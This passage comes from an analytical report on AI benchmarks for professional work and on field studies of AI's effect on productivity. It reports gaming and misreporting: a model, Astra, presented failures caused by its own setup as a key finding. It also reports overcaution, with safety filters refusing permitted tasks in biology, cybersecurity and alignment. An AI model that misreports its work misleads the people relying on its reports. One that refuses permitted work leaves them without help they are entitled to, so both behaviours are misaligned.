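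Part of the old deficit may therefore have come from one weakness that developers could fix. AI companies also had a strong reason to fix it, because they sell agents that operate computers. A domain could take much longer to improve if many separate problems hold it back, or if no company is working on it.

Accounting is another domain where models started behind people and overtook them. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%. On the same tasks, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Claude Opus 5 then succeeded in all 20 of its attempts at four tasks, each in under ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

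The tasks were well defined, and Barton limits the conclusion to work of that kind. Four simplified tasks can't represent accounting, and they leave out nearly everything that made the tax return in the earlier example difficult. But they show how quickly a score can go from useless to perfect once models become capable of a domain's tasks. A pooled score from 2024 would not have shown that such a rise was coming.

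### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

Pooling can hide fast progress as well as slow. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a pooled score, and Sol scores 60.9. Someone who looked only at the index would think the two models were almost the same, but in the same table Astra leads by 23 points on AutomationBench, by 10 on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and by 3 on its internal design tasks. Percentage points on different tests aren't equally hard to gain, so we can't use these leads to rank the domains by speed of progress.

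The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more sophisticated than an average. It has to compare models that never took the same tests, because old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 170 should score 88%.

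Epoch AI infers the difficulties from models that have taken several of the same benchmarks, rather than setting them by hand. Suppose GPT-5 took an easy test along with some older models and a hard test along with some newer ones. Its two scores show how much harder the second test is, which lets Epoch compare the older models with the newer ones. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so adding a benchmark can slightly change a model's index even if nobody has retested that model.

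The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Each benchmark must be scored from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards that use chess-style ratings.

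The index gives each model one capability score to cover all kinds of work. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field. The score also depends on which benchmarks are pooled. For example, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a separate cybersecurity index.

### What the mathematics and software split shows

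To calculate a model's mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from its mathematics results alone. It calculates the software engineering index the same way. Epoch's *AI in math* put Astra's general index at 166 in September 2026. Astra's index was 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general index of 164 and a software engineering index of 167.

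Astra's 170 means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 170. Because this score compares Astra with other language models, it doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense, or that it is closer to the best humans in one than in the other.

The split also can't show which domain is improving faster, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because its method makes every domain's index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. In the invented benchmark from the beginning of this section, suppose the general index rises by ten points while coding scores go from 40% to 90% and other scores from 20% to 22%. To fit those results, the slope in the formula must be about 0.26 for coding and about 0.012 for other work. With such a shallow slope, a gain of two percentage points counts as ten points of capability.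 Both indexes would rise by ten points, so the two domains would appear to be improving equally fast.

Splitting the score by domain can reveal a lasting difference between families of models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software and worse on mathematics than their general index would suggest. By Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics gap was within one point. A customer could use this information to choose between two models with the same general index.

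Small differences between index scores may not be meaningful. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, GPT-5.5 Pro has a general index of 161.7, with an uncertainty range of about 159 to 165. Astra trails Fable 5.1 by three points on software, which is half the width of that range. A domain's index can also be based on as few as two benchmarks.

### Which occupations have benchmarks

To apply your own weights, you need a score for every kind of task in the job, and most occupations have no such scores. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database that lists 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of those tasks (about 5%). Only 208 occupations (23%) have any task with at least five benchmark prompts.

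Coverage varies widely between families of jobs:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

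Six of the 22 families have no covered occupations. Much of the uncovered work is physical, such as construction and food preparation, which nobody would expect a test of software agents to include. The low coverage of teaching and healthcare is more revealing, since both involve a lot of planning, writing and record-keeping that a model could attempt.

The count of 208 is generous because an occupation needs only one task to qualify, while the average occupation in the database has about 20. But Mercor is strict about benchmarks, including only public ones that test agents and that models haven't yet saturated. Written exams for doctors, for instance, wouldn't count.

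Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells evaluations and training data to AI companies and could sell a benchmark for any occupation that lacks one. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Foody writes that every job will need its own agents. Mercor's commercial interest is a reason to check how it chose the 29 benchmarks, but a separate research project, *AI Agents for Human Work*, reached a similar conclusion. It matched the tasks in agent benchmarks to real occupations and found that the tasks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

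No choice of weights can make up for missing tasks. Suppose a benchmark covers 40% of the work in a job, and a model completes 80% of that part. The model could complete anywhere from 32% of the job's work, if it fails everything else, to 92%, if it succeeds at everything else. The only way to narrow that range is to test the model on the other 60%.

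## Results on tests built from professional work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from whole pieces of professional work, such as a tax return or a product animation. A model has to produce something a client could use, so these tests are closer to real jobs than exams or short coding tasks are. Published results range from under 3% to over 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what counts as success.

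### One staff rota on three scales

Suppose the manager of a nursing home asks a model for December's staff rota. A rubric lists 20 requirements, each worth one mark, and the model's rota meets 13 of them. It puts enough people on every shift, uses the home's template and adds up everyone's hours correctly. But two nights have no registered nurse, one carer works 13 days in a row, three people are scheduled on days they had booked off, and the overtime exceeds the budget.

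The rota scores 65%, but the manager can't use it because it leaves a night without a nurse, which the home isn't allowed to do. Fixing it may also take more work than you'd expect from seven missing marks. Moving a nurse to an uncovered night leaves a gap elsewhere, so the manager could end up redoing much of the month.

The rota scores zero if it is graded only on whether the manager would accept it. It might still win if experts compare it with the deputy manager's rota, which might also have left a night without a nurse and been harder to read. For 100 rotas like this one, the average rubric score would be 65%, the acceptance rate would be 0%, and the win rate could be anything up to 100%.

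A high pass mark only partly solves the problem. With a pass mark of 95%, a rota that met 19 of the 20 requirements would pass, even if the unmet requirement was to have a nurse on duty on Christmas night.

### Comparison with a professional

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). *ShellBench* (2026), which reviews several such tests, notes that the experts don't know which version came from a model.

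In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models' work was approaching experts' work in quality and had been improving roughly linearly. In Brand and Burnham's figures, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons with experts' work. A client might have accepted a larger or smaller share of the model's work, because both versions may have needed repairs in some comparisons and both may have been fine in others.

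More recent figures compare models with each other, not with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis. It gives them as Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win a game. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the standard Elo scale, Fable 5 should beat GPT-5.5 about 82% of the time and Sol about 52%. These ratings rank the models, but both models in a comparison could produce work that no client would pay for. OpenAI's results table for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September didn't include GDPval.

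### Acceptance of the whole job

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard to 240 freelance projects. For each project, judges decide whether a client would accept the model's work in place of the freelancer's. Initially, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, according to figures that a reader posted under Hong and colleagues' article on Epoch's test. The reader also wrote that 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

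GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other, but leading models came close to experts on GDPval and scored near zero on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a person's, so the scoring rule can't explain all of the gap. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were multimedia work rather than office documents, and the models had little time and little of the right software, so the 2.5% score partly reflects the harness. The figures are also more than a year old, which makes them weak evidence about current models.

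Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments that tax experts based on real situations and other experts reviewed. Each includes a client's request and a folder of records, usually about 30 files but 123 in one case. The agent has to produce a tax return, supporting calculations, a review or written advice. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric, a standard that falls between averaging rubric scores and requiring the whole job to be acceptable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 10.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 9.2%.

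Scores on GDPx are also low. SemiAnalysis, a firm that publishes research on AI and computer chips, built the test's 206 tasks with 14 specialised data companies. Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the test came out on 1 November 2026. Kan and colleagues report that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

Safety filters sometimes stop the strongest models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and the main GDPx score counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out these three domains and gives partial credit on law and finance tasks, which are normally all-or-nothing. They think there is a case for either ranking. A model that refuses a biologist's question doesn't help the biologist, but the refusal isn't evidence that the model couldn't answer it.

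### The rise on Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, the best result on a new benchmark called Agents' Last Exam was 24.0%. In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra. Most of the jump came from a change in what people were reporting, so it doesn't show that AI became more than twice as good at professional work in three months.

For the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts to submit projects they had already completed, which had taken them days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields of work that people do mainly on computers. An agent gets a description of the task, the input files and a virtual computer with the relevant software, and has five hours to finish. A program then compares its work with a hidden reference. Language models help grade 6.8% of the workflows, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

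The grading usually starts with a requirement that the work must meet to earn any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something; otherwise, they earn marks for accuracy. In the nursing home example, a sensible requirement would be to have a nurse on every night, and the model's rota would then score zero instead of 65%.

Each agent gets two results: its pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full marks, and its average score, which includes partial credit. The 24.0% was the pass rate of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. The Executive Brief gives its average score in June as 42.8%. Astra's 59.3% was an average score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a later leaderboard for the same benchmark, gives both results for both models, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* does the same for Astra on a revised set of tasks:

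| | GPT-5.5, June | GPT-5.5, later leaderboard | Astra, later leaderboard | Astra, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 24.0% | 26.6% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Average score | 42.8% | 47.9% | 59.3% | 73.1% |

The apparent rise was 35 percentage points. Switching from pass rates to average scores accounts for 19 to 25 of those points, depending on whether we use GPT-5.5's results or Astra's. On the later leaderboard, Astra's pass rate is about 8 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and its average score about 11 points higher. These gaps are the best estimate of how much the better model contributed.

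The remaining few points come from GPT-5.5's own results, which rose between June and the later leaderboard. New runs, corrected tasks or changes to the grading could all have caused this. Snorkel AI says the public set has 147 tasks, compared with 152 in the original paper, but a change in the number of tasks probably isn't the cause, because its leaderboard percentages fit a total of 152. Astra's 34.2%, for instance, is 52 passes out of 152.

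OpenAI didn't label the 59.3% as an average that includes partial credit, though it did label the OSWorld 2.0 scores in the next row of the table as partial. It had also left out this label in July, when it reported a "new high" of 53.6 for Sol and compared it with 40.5 for Fable 5. The 40.5 was Fable 5's average score in June, when its pass rate was 22.0%. OpenAI's comparisons between models are therefore consistent, and they mislead only when someone compares these averages with a pass rate.

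The revised set, v1.1, makes comparisons over time harder still. It has 122 public tasks, and the same Astra model has a pass rate 8 points higher on it than on the old set. Sol's pass rate hardly changed, and its average score fell from 53.6% to 48.4%, so the new set isn't easier for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra now has the best pass rate on v1.1, at 47.5%. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* also lists two kinds of result from Google, a pass rate of 39.5% in October and an average score of 75.8% in November.

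Progress on the hardest tasks is clearer. The original paper sorted the tasks into tiers, and in June GPT-5.5 in Codex passed none of the 38 in the hardest tier. On the later leaderboard, Astra passed four of them and Claude Opus 5.5 passed six. Even in the easiest tier, where its average score was 82.3%, Astra passed only 52.2% of the tasks.

### What partial credit is good for

Partial credit can show progress that pass rates hide. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs on eight agent benchmarks, many of which measure a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs. Grading each run only as a pass or a fail made different results look the same. In one programming contest, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them only on whether they beat the median human. Hu also ran models on another benchmark,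 and some with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity it measured.

The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam contains similar ties. Five models have a pass rate of 27%, but their average scores range from 45.1% to 52.9%. The average scores are useful to a researcher tracking which of these models is improving. A manager deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know the pass rate and whether the grading covers everything that would make the work unusable.

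Many rubrics don't check whether the agent did any damage while doing the task. Of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* reviews, only AutomationBench includes a safety component. If an agent wrote a good report but emailed a confidential draft to the wrong person, a test that grades only the report would miss what an employer would consider a serious failure.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

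In its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The project grew out of an experiment in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over parts of the job to AI. According to Hong and colleagues, the AI failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

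In the larger October round, the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch judged their work against a rubric based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

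Some parts of a rubric are much easier than others, so the 65% doesn't mean AI did 65% of the work. For instance, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

A single mistake spoiled an otherwise complete report by Astra, which had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra limited the length of the models' output too tightly, so in 22% of the runs they couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled. Spotting the mistake meant checking how Astra had set up the experiment, which is much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

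Fable 5.1's failure on the design task was easier to see. Epoch gave it many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result was so crowded with information that it didn't communicate its point, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple chart from the same request. The job included deciding what to leave out, but a rubric that rewarded each included fact would rate the crowded chart highly if everything on it were correct.

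Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. This is the most direct evidence from the test that a model can meet a professional standard, but the task no longer counts toward the score. If the October average covered 11 equally weighted tasks, adding the chart task back at 100% would raise it from 65% to about 68%. As Epoch removes more tasks that AI can do, the average could stay flat even while AI automates more and more work.

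The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees when Hong tested them in November. That result alone doesn't show whether the gap had narrowed, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the rubric to meeting 90% and still fall short.

### Clear tasks and open-ended tasks

In Epoch's October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. The basic chart and the graphic in Epoch's style illustrate this. Both are pictures of data, but the chart has a fairly clear specification, while the model had to infer the standard for the graphic from earlier work.

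Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded open-ended work from Agents' Last Exam, so its results provide little evidence of how well AI does such work. Their guidelines rule out "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nobody could check the result objectively. They allow a request to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the new version's maps and characters with the original's, although a designer's client is more likely to want a new game than a copy of an old one.

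Agents need professional knowledge even when the instructions are clear. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, running in the Claude Code harness, by cause. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than from mistakes in carrying it out. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the specialist software a professional would use. The main tool for 34% of the public tasks was a program with a graphical interface, but most agents made little use of such interfaces.

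A clear tax question can hide an open-ended one. In an example from Surge AI, a client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether completing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Up to $250,000 of the gain can be tax-free if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates meet this condition.

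But the agent didn't warn Anna that the condition has a deadline. If the sale slips past August 2027, the five-year period will start after August 2022 and no longer contain two full years of residence. A good adviser would mention this, since property sales are often delayed. Astra overlooked the deadline in all five attempts, while Opus found it every time. This fits METR's data, in which models often succeed or fail consistently on a given task. A client who asked Astra to try again would probably have got the same incomplete advice.

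Other assignments in the test contain evidence that contradicts the client. One company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its work crews shows jobs in five states, which may mean it owes tax in the others. In another, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption.

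Some messy work is easy to check. *ShellBench* describes AutomationBench as a set of 600 office workflows across 47 simulated apps, with misleading records and company rules that the agent has to respect. A program checks whether everything ended up in the right state. OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol, so models can improve quickly at handling conflicting information when a program can grade the outcome. There is much less evidence of similar progress on work that requires taste or unprompted advice.

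None of these tests gave models the same job both with and without clear instructions, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of the pattern. We also can't compare domains by their scores alone, because test makers chose how hard to make the tasks. Among the leaderboards listed by Snorkel AI, the best result is 71.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, and both test coding. The best result on MBABench 2.0, which tests building financial models in spreadsheets, is 15.8%. Depending on which coding score we compared with this one, we could wrongly conclude that AI is better at coding than at finance or equally bad at both.

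Even within a single benchmark, a domain's score can rest on very few tasks. Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. They suggest that models get more practice in domains close to coding. That is plausible, but v1.1 of the benchmark has only two education tasks and two law tasks, so one unusually hard task could change the result for a whole domain.

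### Which work to test

Kan and colleagues object to GDPval's choice of domains by share of GDP, partly because of the cost of the best models. They argue that many tasks already don't justify paying for a model as expensive as Fable 5.2. GDPx therefore covers 11 domains where they expect the strongest models to matter most. They make the same criticism of Agents' Last Exam, whose makers chose its fields from a US government list of occupations.

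The costs on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard support part of this argument. Snorkel AI estimates that a full run cost $1,100 with Astra and $21 with GPT-6 Luna. Luna passed 38 tasks (25.0%) and Astra passed 52, so Astra's 14 additional passes cost about $77 each. That could be a low price for a chip design task but too high for a routine spreadsheet.

But the same figures count against using GDPx to judge AI's effect on the economy. If cheap models can do a lot of ordinary work, much of AI's value may come from tasks that GDPx leaves out. A company with thousands of simple invoices to process cares more about Luna's reliability on that task than about Astra's ability to design a chip. GDPx's difficulty helps it distinguish between the strongest models, but also makes it a poor guide to routine work even in the domains it covers, because a model that fails a very hard legal task may still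 be good at summarising leases.

A higher overall score on GDPx could come mainly from four of its 11 domains that involve a lot of programming: software engineering, cybersecurity, AI alignment and "recursive self-improvement" (using AI to build better AI). GDPval's broader sample is better for finding out whether progress extends beyond coding, provided that OpenAI reports results for each occupation. GDPx is more useful to a research company choosing between the two or three strongest models.

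### Who makes the tests

Most of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells the models it tests on GDPval. Surge AI sells training data, and so does Scale AI, one of the two makers of the Remote Labor Index. Agents' Last Exam comes from the University of California, Berkeley, but Snorkel AI, another supplier of training data, helped fund it and contributed to the work, and Snorkel's Vincent Sunn Chen is on the organising team. SemiAnalysis sells research rather than models, but it relied on data companies to make the GDPx tasks.

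OpenAI sells models, so it benefits from high scores, and it reported the average score on Agents' Last Exam. Surge sells training data, so it benefits from tests that show what models still can't do, and it counted only work that meets 95% of a rubric. Both are reasonable ways to measure performance, but each suits the company that chose it, so the figures can be accurate and still leave a one-sided impression.

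Epoch doesn't sell any of the models it tested, but its staff are judging whether AI can do their own jobs, so they might be stricter with a model than with a colleague. On the other hand, they benefit from handing over tedious work, as they did with the basic charts.

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders check whether the grading is fair. OpenAI has released 220 GDPval tasks, and Surge has put its tax assignments online. But AI companies can then train on published tasks, deliberately or not. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to replace the public ones regularly with tasks from the private set. This makes contamination less likely, but outsiders can't check the quality of the private tasks.

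## What happened when AI was used in actual work

Even a test built from professional work differs from a job, because nobody has to use the results. Several studies have looked at what changed when people used AI in their own work. They count the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its output, which benchmarks leave out, and one follows the output into the next stage of the work. Most of this evidence comes from software, where AI has been used most.

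### A trial with experienced programmers

The best-known trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment prevented developers from choosing AI for the tasks that suited it, which would have made the tools look more useful than they were.

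The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers knew their code extremely well. METR's contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same fixes, and a model starts with about as little context on a project as a contractor does. A model could therefore help a newcomer a great deal and still slow down the person who wrote the code.

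In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant accepts that developers using those models were plausibly slowed down on a selected kind of task while believing they were faster. The participant objects only to broader readings of the result, and concedes that it is a reason to be less confident about feeling faster today. The finding that developers misjudged their speed is still relevant because many surveys measure the benefits of AI by asking people how much time it saves them.

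### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

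METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves this developer 20% of their time overall, but if they hold back those four tasks, the experiment will measure no saving.

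Some people nevertheless reported the 18% as METR's new finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, points out that this is a misreading. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

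As AI tools improve, it gets harder to find people who will give them up for an experiment. Researchers have therefore turned to records of ordinary work, which are plentiful but lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

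The company reached its target in the tenth month. An active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and then grew with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times the old level.

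The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or AI review tools could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so the effect of AI is between 1.5 and 2.09. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split changes in two to meet the target. Longer working hours explained little of the gain either.

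The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat. That is good news, but reverts are a crude measure of quality, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. The number of reverts also grew, because there were more changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

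People also reviewed a smaller share of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of developers reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. In METR's study of SWE-bench solutions, human maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. If a company's reviewers approve such code without comment, its faults can stay in the software without ever leading to a revert.

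Public projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

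At the company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, which makes them more like the newer code. The difference between newer and older code may partly explain why Becker and colleagues found a slowdown in mature projects.

The period also included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered large advances. He and colleagues found no sign that, after either release, developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that the new models made no difference, because by then almost everyone at the company was using AI, and the method can't detect an improvement that reached everybody.

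### From code to releases and downloads

A pull request benefits users only once its changes reach them in a release. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show how much the added code was worth.

A large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in releases if AI doesn't speed up the other stages. Suppose a team needs ten days for a release: four to write the code and six to decide what to build, review the code, test it and prepare it for users. If AI cuts the coding time to two days, the release takes eight days, and the team can ship 25% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could ship only 67% more.

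Data from He and colleagues suggest that the later stages can get slower as well. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of the same size by the same author. To keep up, the company let AI do more of the reviewing, which speeds up the queue but leaves people knowing less about their own code.

More releases don't necessarily lead to more downloads either. Many people already have a calendar app and don't need another, and those who need a new program may take months to find it. Download counts also leave out some benefits, such as a bug fix for existing users or a tool that a company builds for its own staff. Still, if AI lets developers satisfy a large unmet demand for software, downloads should eventually rise.

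Coding benchmarks measure the first of these stages, so even an accurate score could be a poor predictor of how much more software people will end up using.

### How OpenAI counts the tasks its agents complete

OpenAI has published data on how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Completion rates are closer to what a benchmark measures than the number of releases is, but these tasks come from people who needed the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

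OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company produced such figures. An AI agent classified sessions by whether the task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The length of each task was an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR pays people to do most of its tasks and times them. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so these details may have changed.

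Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. If 30 of every 100 sessions have no clear outcome, and agents succeed in 46% of the other 70 (about 32 sessions), the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It would probably be towards the lower end if researchers who get a useless answer tend to drop the task without comment.

Requiring agents to work unaided understates how useful they are. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have been a single sentence of clarification, which an employee would also ask for. A researcher who spends two minutes helping an agent finish six hours' work still saves a lot of time, but the task doesn't count as one the agent completed unaided.

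The trend is harder to interpret than the level, because people change what they delegate. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 60% on clearly specified tasks and 10% on vague ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers give it are clear, it succeeds at 23% overall. If they learn what it is good at and 72% of their requests are clear, it succeeds at 46%. These rates match OpenAI's two figures for tasks of two to four hours, so those figures could have risen without any progress in AI.

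The bias can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate. In its September report, OpenAI says that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much vaguer than another. The published rates don't show which bias was larger. To find out, OpenAI could save a sample of the March tasks and give them to the October agents.

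Success also varied widely within AI research. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The second kind is programming, which is supposedly what AI does best. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, which could explain part of the difference. But besides passing tests, code that serves a model to millions of people has to be fast, reliable and compatible with a large existing system.

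Researchers at OpenAI find the agents valuable. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Others interviewed for the report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. These opinions are compatible if the researchers can easily spot the agents' failures.

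### Naam's comparison with benchmark time horizons

METR's 50% time horizons had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so a success rate below 50% on tasks of two to four hours looks surprisingly low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference by comparing the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark results would predict for the same models. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google.

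Naam got the predictions by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons. A second comparison used the best model available on 1 September, which had a predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the first comparison used the same internal figures, its predicted horizons were between six and seven hours.

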